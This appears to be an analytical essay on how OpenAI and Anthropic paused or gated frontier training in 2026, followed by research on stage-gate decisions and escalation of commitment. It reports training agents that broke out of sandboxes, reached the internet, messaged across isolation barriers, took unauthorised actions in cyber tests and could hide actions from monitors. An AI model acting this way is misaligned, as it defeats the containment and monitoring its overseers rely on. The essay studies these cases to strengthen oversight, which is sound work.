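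OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. It used the time to harden its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Before the pause, it had mainly monitored internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, and it had not monitored some other training and test jobs that used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

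Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI has cited the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, while noting that it did not halt all research.

A second slowdown began on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure environments. The company moved safety and alignment jobs first so that this research could restart before research on making the model more capable.

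OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. On 18 August, it said it would first use smaller runs and evaluations to assess the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It started the large run ten days later, and said in a post on 1 September that it had first put new safety and security requirements in place.

OpenAI's explanation covers the safeguards but not the results of the smaller runs. The same post includes good alignment results for Astra, but the large run was for future versions, and OpenAI didn't cite those results as a reason for restarting. The company may well have had the evidence it wanted, but outsiders can only tell that it considered the training environment ready.

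There is a reasonable case for giving the environment more weight. Suppose a small run produces a model that makes no attempt to break out in 3,000 test tasks. By the 3/n rule, this rules out a rate above about 0.1%. If the large run involves 10 million attempts at tasks, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 10,000 attempts to break out, even if the larger model behaved no worse than the small one. Good results from smaller runs can't replace safeguards that would stop the model from breaking out. But OpenAI had said it wanted evidence of alignment before proceeding, so it should have reported whether it got that evidence.

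Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring is a continuing expense, equal to roughly 20% of the computing it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored half, that would add about 10% to the total.

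### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

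The run already had a safety case. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the two assumptions behind it: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held, since the monitoring system raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it.

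But the run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August rule gave staff only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm in the most serious cases. An alert is of limited use if nobody is sure who should act on it. The central system OpenAI described in November addresses this weakness directly, since it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

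OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. By dropping the model, OpenAI avoided having to rely on the argument that the penalty was already correcting it.

A company that drops a model may be able to keep its pretraining, which makes a no-go much less expensive. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after the incident, but hoped to go back to the same base model and do further reinforcement learning from there. Astra wasn't one of the models in the September pause, as thezvi points out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

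OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its internet restrictions and do more red-teaming of the system. The first condition required a particular result, but OpenAI could meet the second whatever the red team found.

The red team found that OpenAI's agents had discovered previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how the company had set up its own services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents used these to break out of their sandboxes, move from one system to another and connect to the internet. They could also exchange messages across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

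OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. The easy routes are acceptable only if someone acts on the alert quickly, which hadn't happened on 20 September.

A company could instead set a standard for the red-teaming beforehand. Suppose two teams attack the same system separately. One finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of the flaws are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If its 8 flaws are also 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain undiscovered. The company could require a fresh test after the repairs, and resume training only if the estimated number of undiscovered flaws is below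 one. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams of agents built on the same model would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

There was also some doubt about the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they hadn't verified the fixes. This doesn't show that OpenAI restarted too early, because the monitors in a training run may differ from those in production.

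### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases in training

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed making a version of this procedure routine. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity, making it hard to be as rigorous as engineers in aviation or nuclear power.

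The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines ask for:

- **Rewards:** Developers should check training tasks for loopholes, partly by hand, and penalise models that exploit them.
- **Test recognition:** They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the run can't continue.
- **Written reasoning:** Automated graders should not see it. If they did, a model could learn to write whatever reasoning earned a good grade, and monitors would learn less from reading it.
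- **Containment:** Developers should use checkpoints from the run itself to attack the sandbox, after analysing whether it is safe to do so.
- **Records:** They should store transcripts of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Response:** A serious alert should call a member of staff and pause the run automatically, before any harm occurs.

The advice on containment partly solves the problem of testing safeguards with an older, weaker model, because a checkpoint from last week is a much better stand-in for the model in training than last year's release. The advice on automatic pauses deals with what went wrong on 20 September.

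The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They would put a gate inside a training run, because OpenAI wants developers to produce the documentation before they continue training. But a duty to produce documents isn't a criterion for continuing, since a developer could honestly document three known flaws in its sandbox and carry on. The proposal would work as a gate only if someone could read the document and refuse to let training continue.

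The September incident is evidence both for and against the proposal. The safety case didn't prevent the failure, because one of its assumptions was wrong and nobody had noticed. But because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it could tell immediately which part of the argument had failed. Other runs presumably relied on the same network restrictions, which would explain why OpenAI paused them too. Without a written argument, the company might have treated the incident as one agent's misbehaviour and stopped only that agent's run.

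thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By 18 November, the company said that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This also goes some way to meet the complaint from Feakins and colleagues that AI developers leave the safety case until the model is finished.

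### Anthropic's summer pause and delayed pretraining

Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after Claude models took unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. The company also built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person.

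When an alarm goes off, Anthropic's system ends the task before anyone has judged the alarm, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the work to continue. OpenAI's August rule let work continue for up to 30 minutes while staff investigated. Anthropic's system will interrupt more harmless tasks, but that probably matters little when a training run contains millions of tasks.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed both companies' pauses as a first step. But he wanted pacing to be "predictable, verifiable" and to apply to all frontier developers, rather than depend on ad hoc decisions to slow down.

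On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that there was no credible concern about a particular incident. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

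The start of pretraining is a sensible place for a security gate, because there are no weights to steal yet. If the gate delays the run, the company can use the reserved chips for other work.

The argument from alignment is less obvious, since reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and does much to shape how a model acts. But OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour partly to changes it made in pretraining, so pretraining matters for alignment too. Anthropic would find it expensive to change the pretraining afterwards.

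Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks is nearly half its lead. But Anthropic may finish the model less than six weeks late. If better preparation saved two weeks of work during the run, for example, the delay would be four weeks.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. It can use the model immediately for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He wants the law to require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using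 a significantly more powerful model in research on making future models more capable.

Waiting to use a new model delays a company more if the model is more useful for research. Suppose the model would make research *s* times as fast, and the company has to wait *T* days before using it. During the wait, researchers spend *T* days on work that would have taken *T/s* days with the new model. The next model is therefore *T*(1 − 1/*s*) days late.

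| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

The wait slows progress only a little while AI is a modest help with research, and more as AI takes over the research, which makes it useful as a speed limit. Even if a new model could finish the remaining research in an afternoon, a company with a 90-day wait could produce only about four generations of models a year. A 14-day wait would allow about 26, so it would do little to limit the pace.

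At present, a 14-day wait probably delays each new model by only a few days. According to techtrenches.dev, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration came from the company's own use of AI. Several generations of models contributed to that acceleration, so a single new one presumably adds much less. The delay would be even shorter if staff normally took about a week to start using a new model.

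The exemption makes sense, because safety staff need time with a new model before anyone uses it to build the next one. But the boundary of safety work is unclear. A better method for detecting cheating during training makes a model more honest, and may also make it better at finishing tasks properly. If Anthropic counts work on such a method as alignment research, staff can use the new model for it on the first day.

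Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt. techtrenches.dev objects that he doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by giving the list of jobs to the outside evaluators it already has on site and letting them report how many they considered misclassified.

### The dispute over verifying a delay

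techtrenches.dev makes a similar complaint about the pretraining delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, nobody outside will see the run begin, and the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

The blog also found that the delay wasn't new. It quotes the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. There, the company said it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Anthropic listed this among the risks to investors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors.

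Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a risk in its prospectus five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure, so his essay contained less news than the headlines suggested. But the filing also shows that he didn't invent the delay for the essay. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blog techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. According to the blog, the filing mentioned only protection against theft of the weights, and the essay added alignment. Anthropic may have added the second aim later or left it out of the filing.

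Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. techtrenches.dev concludes that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost, but also notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay. They could also have thought it costly but worthwhile if they expected it to prevent a theft.

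Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies alone, and he proposes legislation and embedded evaluators. Evaluators could confirm the dates and inspect the security work. But thezvi reports that companies promised evaluators full access and are giving them less, partly to protect trade secrets. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An evaluator may therefore know whether the delay was real but be unable to show anyone the evidence.

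Better records of the dates would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic could deposit its training schedule with an auditor, who would later confirm that the run had started six weeks late. But a company that wanted credit for a delay could schedule a run for November while expecting its engineers to be ready only in January. The auditor would then confirm the delay, even though the company had never expected to start earlier.

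The standard for resuming matters more than the length of the delay, and it is easier to check. A company could commit to starting a training run only after a hired team, given an ordinary employee's account and 30 days, fails to copy an existing model's weights. An evaluator could verify that without knowing when the company first meant to begin. Anthropic has instead said that it must be satisfied with its progress. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out.

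OpenAI did somewhat better in September, because it published its two conditions while the pause was still in force. But it did not disclose the restart until 23 October, when its most capable models had been back in training for 22 days, so anyone who doubted that it had met the conditions could not object before then.

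## When a gate becomes a formality

OpenAI restarted training in October after meeting two conditions it had set for itself. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a worse report from the red team would have kept training paused. If training would have restarted no matter what the team could realistically have found, the gate was a formality.

To test whether a gate has become a formality, imagine different evidence and ask what the company would have done. Suppose a misuse filter blocked 993 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the executive approved the launch. If the filter had blocked only 962, would she have delayed the launch, or launched anyway with a promise to improve the filter? The paperwork for the real decision looks the same in both cases. The imagined result has to be realistic, because almost any company would stop a model whose filter blocked nothing, even if its gate was usually a formality.

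A gate also needs tests that have a fair chance of finding problems. An executive may sincerely intend to stop any dangerous model, but if her testers have only one afternoon, they will rarely find a reason to stop one. The chance that a gate stops a bad model is the chance that testing exposes the problem, multiplied by the chance that the result then changes the decision. If tests expose 90% of bad models but the executive overrules nine out of ten bad results, the gate stops 9% of bad models. The gate also stops 9% if the executive acts on 90% of bad results but the tests expose only 10% of bad models.

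### What a high pass rate can mean

Suppose 20 models reach a company's gate and all 20 pass. If a working gate refuses 5% of models, it would still pass 20 in a row about 36% of the time, so the record is weak evidence of a formality. It is weaker still if teams know what the gate requires and fix problems before they get there. The difference shows up in what happened before the meeting, as in these two invented companies:

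| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reached the gate | 20 | 20 |
| Models that passed | 20 | 20 |
| Models with a bad result in early tests | 8 | 8 |
| Of those, fixed before the gate | 8 | 1 |
| Passed with the problem unresolved | 0 | 7 |

Company B's gate let through seven models with known problems. Company A's gate may have led its engineers to fix problems before the gate decision, although they might have fixed them anyway. One way to check is to compare problems the gate covers with those it doesn't. If engineers fix all eight failures of the misuse filter, which the gate covers, but only two of ten cases of flattery, which it doesn't, the gate probably made a difference.

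*Decision Gate 4*, a University at Buffalo guide to product development, draws on a survey of 105 business units. Its best practices include tough go/no-go points "where projects really do get killed" and measuring whether effective gates are being held. Counting kills is the easy way to measure this, but if a company rewarded its gatekeepers for kills, they would soon make token ones.

### Gates without teeth

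Cooper has complained for years about weak gates. He argues that companies end up with too many projects partly because they fail to kill the bad ones in time. His remedies include success criteria, clearly identified gatekeepers and rules for how those gatekeepers behave. In *Optimizing the Stage-Gate Process*, Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt describe how the best companies build tougher gates, at which senior managers rate projects on a scorecard and rank them against each other.

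Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017) make much the same complaint in a McKinsey article, *Make milestones matter with 'decision gates'*. They write that at most organisations the meetings are often "little more than reviews of product maturity", with little attention to the decision itself. Like Cooper, McKinsey earns money from advice on gates, so it has a reason to find other organisations' gates ineffective.

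A safety gate probably becomes a formality more easily than a commercial one. When Cooper's gatekeepers kill a weak product, its budget and engineers go to a better one, so someone inside the company welcomes the decision. Most of the people who benefit from a safety no-go are outside the company and will never know it happened.

### How bad evidence loses its force

A gate can become a formality when the launch date is fixed before the evidence is in. Suppose a company has announced a launch for 1 June, the final tests finish on 29 May, and a better filter would take three weeks to build. Any bad result would mean a public cancellation, so everyone involved in the decision has a reason to look for a way to interpret the result as acceptable. If the company had promised only to launch within a month of finishing the tests, it could have built the filter and kept its promise.

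A fixed date also leaves less time for testing. Testers who are short of time can run the standard tests but can't follow up odd results, which are often the first sign of an unfamiliar problem. Nobody established what was behind the GPT-4o testers' unease before the launch.

Often the team being judged also produces the evidence. It chooses many of the tests, decides which apparent failures are grading errors, and writes the summary that the executive reads. Suppose a filter should block all 1,000 requests in a test but blocks 985, and ten of the 15 failures are borderline. If the team counts all ten as grading errors, the executive sees a score of 995, without anyone having lied.

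The gate can also come after the real commitment. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how the phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources, and found that projects could escalate through the process meant to keep early commitments small. Early on, uncertainty was so high that managers could hardly disprove a business case. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing the project, which discouraged them from updating the case. When they did revise a case downwards, the extra attention it attracted seemed to make cancellation *less* likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern at a second company.

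This result is worrying for AI developers, who face the same sequence. They lack evidence at the early gates and may be unwilling to stop by the time they reach the late ones, so a company could have six gates and be unlikely to decide on a no-go at any of them.

Conditions attached to an approval can go unmet. Suppose an executive approves a model provided that staff review the logs every week, restrict access to vetted users and repeat the tests after a month. If each has an independent 80% chance of being met, all three are met about half the time. The go decision still stands when they aren't, unless it expires if nobody confirms the conditions. NASA put a condition of this kind on the shuttle's O-rings and then waived it for every flight up to Challenger.

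### Experiments on failing projects

Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing choice *escalation of commitment*. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the experiment that made the idea famous, in which 240 business students played an executive. Some first put research money into one of two projects, learned how that project had gone, and then divided a further $20 million between the two. The others made only the later decision.

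Among the 119 people who had made the first choice themselves, those who heard that it had gone badly put 64.8% of the new money back into it, compared with 46.0% for those who heard that it had gone well. The natural explanation is that people spend more on a failing choice because they want to prove that they were right to make it.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) pointed out in *Escalation Bias* that Staw's students didn't have enough information to work out which investment would pay better. Staw had therefore shown that they behaved differently after bad news, but not that they behaved wrongly, since a struggling project might well need more money. Armstrong and his co-authors also ran seven comparisons of their own, with 365 students deciding on advertising or product design, and escalation did not appear in five of them.

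Later attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), which had 365 participants, reports no sign of escalation, since people invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support. Staw's experiment alone is therefore too weak a basis for designing a gate.

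*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) came much closer to a gate decision. Its participants were senior executives deciding whether to keep or drop a failing new product. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) used the same setting with slightly different figures. In its version, a company considers spending $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved valve for large trucks. Two years after the launch, the valve's market share is far below forecast because of a production fault that nobody can correct. An analyst's report shows that selling the equipment would bring in substantially more than the company can expect from carrying on.

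Here the participants had the figures they needed, and on those figures the right answer was to stop. The results from the 1997 study, as Biyalogorsky and his co-authors report them, were:

| Who decided | Share who kept the product |
|---|---|
| 20 academic experts, given the financial figures | None |
| Managers in the control condition | 34% (14 of 41) |
| Managers in the other conditions | 45% to 100%, depending on the condition |

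Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five remedies. Giving managers better information made little difference. Asking them at launch to write their own rule for when to stop also made little difference, and some ignored the rule they had written. Committing managers at launch to a preset rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the second decision worked marginally better still. No remedy brought commitment down to the level in the control condition.

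The 2006 experiment partly explains why bringing in a new decision-maker helps but isn't enough. Some participants decided on the launch themselves, with a promotion at stake. For others, a boss made the decision after asking for their opinion anonymously, and they spent the next two years on a different project. Of the 130 people in the analysis, 68 (52%) kept the losing product. Those who had made the launch decision kept it more often, but having made that decision no longer had a statistically significant effect once Biyalogorsky and colleagues controlled for people's beliefs about the product's prospects.

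In one laboratory experiment, how people read new figures depended on whether they had started out optimistic. Optimists read the figures too favourably and reduced the weight they gave a factor when the news about it was bad. A launch team could do the same with a model that fails a virology test but passes a refusal test, by deciding after seeing the results that refusals matter more. The participants were mostly business students, and the researchers called the result highly unexpected, but it suggests that a gatekeeper can be biased without having an earlier decision to defend.

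### Testing time and access at AI companies

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models from months to days. People familiar with the process said that testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

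Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, with the same chance of finding it each day. They have about an 8% chance of finding it in five days and a 95% chance in 180. Automation that made them ten times as fast would raise the five-day chance to 57%, but they would have to be 36 times as fast to reach 95% in five days.

So OpenAI's reply is a partial answer. Automation may well speed up a known test by that much, because a computer can run thousands of questions overnight, but it helps less with problems nobody has anticipated, such as those with OpenAI's long-running model.

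Frequent releases have made long tests harder to fit in. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a six-month test of one would still be running when the next arrived. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. Those dates help explain why Anthropic leans on comparisons with the previous model, though they don't show how long testing took, because testers can start on a checkpoint and work on two models at once.

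The system cards of 2026 tend to count tasks and hours of effort, so they are a poor guide to how many days testing lasted. The 1,000 hours that testers spent attacking Claude Fable 5 could be 50 people working for half a week. The Mythos hold, Astra's period of restricted use and Anthropic's 14-day wait are better signs that companies have begun to allow more time, though a wait helps only if someone is testing during it and can extend it.

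Outside testers' access has improved more clearly than their freedom to report what they find. METR has examined unreleased or internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies have had a say in what it published. If a company ignores a problem that an outside tester finds, the tester may therefore not be able to tell anyone who would object.

### Remedies

Written triggers should help if the right person writes them. The executives who wrote their own stopping rules did little better than those without any, while a preset rule worked fairly well. A launch team should therefore not choose the result that would stop its own model. The head of safety or a board committee could set it before testing starts, and an engineer could have the authority to close access if that result occurs. Even then, the company has written its own trigger and can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its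 pledge to pause. Only a regulator or a contract can give a company a rule that it didn't write.

Having a different person reconsider the decision has the best support among the remedies tested, but the support isn't strong. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending in which a change of decision-maker reduced escalation without eliminating it. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts, classes a 2022 test of changing who is responsible as mixed. *Vicarious Entrapment* gives Lyndon Johnson as an example of a new decision-maker who escalated. He inherited a commitment of 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, a president of his own party, and the number had reached 537,000 near the end of his administration.

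If optimism is the main problem, the new person should have no earlier opinion of the model, but such people are scarce in an AI company. Almost everyone there has heard for months how good the next model will be, and many own shares. A board member or an outside specialist would have fewer expectations but need longer to understand the evidence. A company can reduce the problem by choosing the person early, keeping them away from the launch plans, and requiring them to write down how a go decision might prove wrong.

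Outsiders can apply the counterfactual test themselves only if the company publishes its reasons and says which result would have changed its decision. "We judged the risk acceptable" is compatible with any result. Even a real no-go can leave the standard unclear, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. A company would be more convincing if it gave its criterion to an auditor before the tests and published it with the decision. If it worried about helping attackers, it could leave out the details of dangerous tests.

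Publication may do less to improve the decision itself. People who know they will have to explain a decision might think harder about it, or they might just prepare a better explanation. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed 2021 attempt to reproduce earlier findings on how accountability affects escalation.

Embedded evaluators can watch the decision as it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He cites bank regulation as a precedent, since some supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. Outside evaluators have since begun work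 at Anthropic.

This could be a big improvement on testing a finished model, because someone who sits in on the discussions can see whether a bad result changes anything. An evaluator would know, for instance, that the launch date was already fixed, or that the team had run a sixth test and left it out of the summary. But the role as Amodei describes it doesn't include a veto. People who work beside a team every day may also come to share its view of which risks are normal. Rotating them would help, though some expertise would be lost.

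An internal audit is less visible but could address the question more directly. Internal auditors work for the company, or for a firm it hires, and report to its board rather than to the managers they examine. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on AI companies examined the companies' compliance with their own safety frameworks. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models from audits of the surrounding systems and audits of governance, which includes release gates and the power to override them. Governance audits cost relatively little, cause little delay, and stay valid longer because a company changes its committees less often than its models.

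An auditor of a gate should look for documented cases in which the policy changed a decision. For every bad result from the past year or two, the auditor should check whether the company delayed the model, strengthened a safeguard, narrowed access, or did nothing. Finding no changes is strong evidence against the gate only if there were enough bad results. If 15 serious results led to no change, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 18% of such results lead to one. If there were only two, the rate could still be as high as 78%.

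The auditor would count the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as a case in which the evidence changed the outcome, and would count the launch of the GPT-4o update despite the testers' unease against the gate. The auditor would also have to consider how much the company gave up with each change, because a company that knew about the audit could arrange a few refusals that barely affected it, such as a two-day delay to a minor feature, and present them as proof that the gate worked.

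To do this, auditors need access to sensitive material, including early drafts and test results that never reached the executive. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting different auditors see different levels of detail, and say that in-house auditors pose less of a security risk than outside ones. But in-house auditors are also less independent, particularly at a fast-moving company still run by its founders. A company could combine the two by employing a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists.

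### When the remedy becomes a formality too

Each of these remedies adds people, documents or meetings, and a company can treat an audit as a formality just as easily as a gate. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product developers' association PDMA, says that stage-gate "was never intended as added bureaucracy", which suggests that it has become bureaucratic in practice. Feakins and colleagues' warning about "paper safety" also applies here.

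More checks can make a gate weaker. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 60% of serious problems. Five equally careful reviewers working independently would together catch 99%. But if each relies on the other four to be careful, and so catches only 15%, together they catch 56%, less than the single reviewer. They also take longer, and afterwards nobody is clearly to blame.

The objection is therefore right about adding procedure in general, but it has less force against particular procedures, because a company can apply the counterfactual test to those too. If an audit has never changed how a gate works, or a second signer has never disagreed with the first, the company should find out why and then fix or drop the procedure. Cooper responded to bureaucracy by proposing leaner gates, with less paperwork and clearer authority to say no. At an AI company, that might mean giving the decision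 to one named person, who gets a single page with the criterion and the result, and direct access to the full evidence and to anyone who disagrees.

A developer can also run drills. Once or twice a year, the head of safety could give the gatekeepers a realistic file for an invented model, with a serious failure in the results, and see whether they reject it. The gatekeepers would know that drills happen but not which file is the drill, and they would be told before anyone acted on their decision. If they approved the file, the drill would show, without harming anyone, that their review had been a formality in that case.
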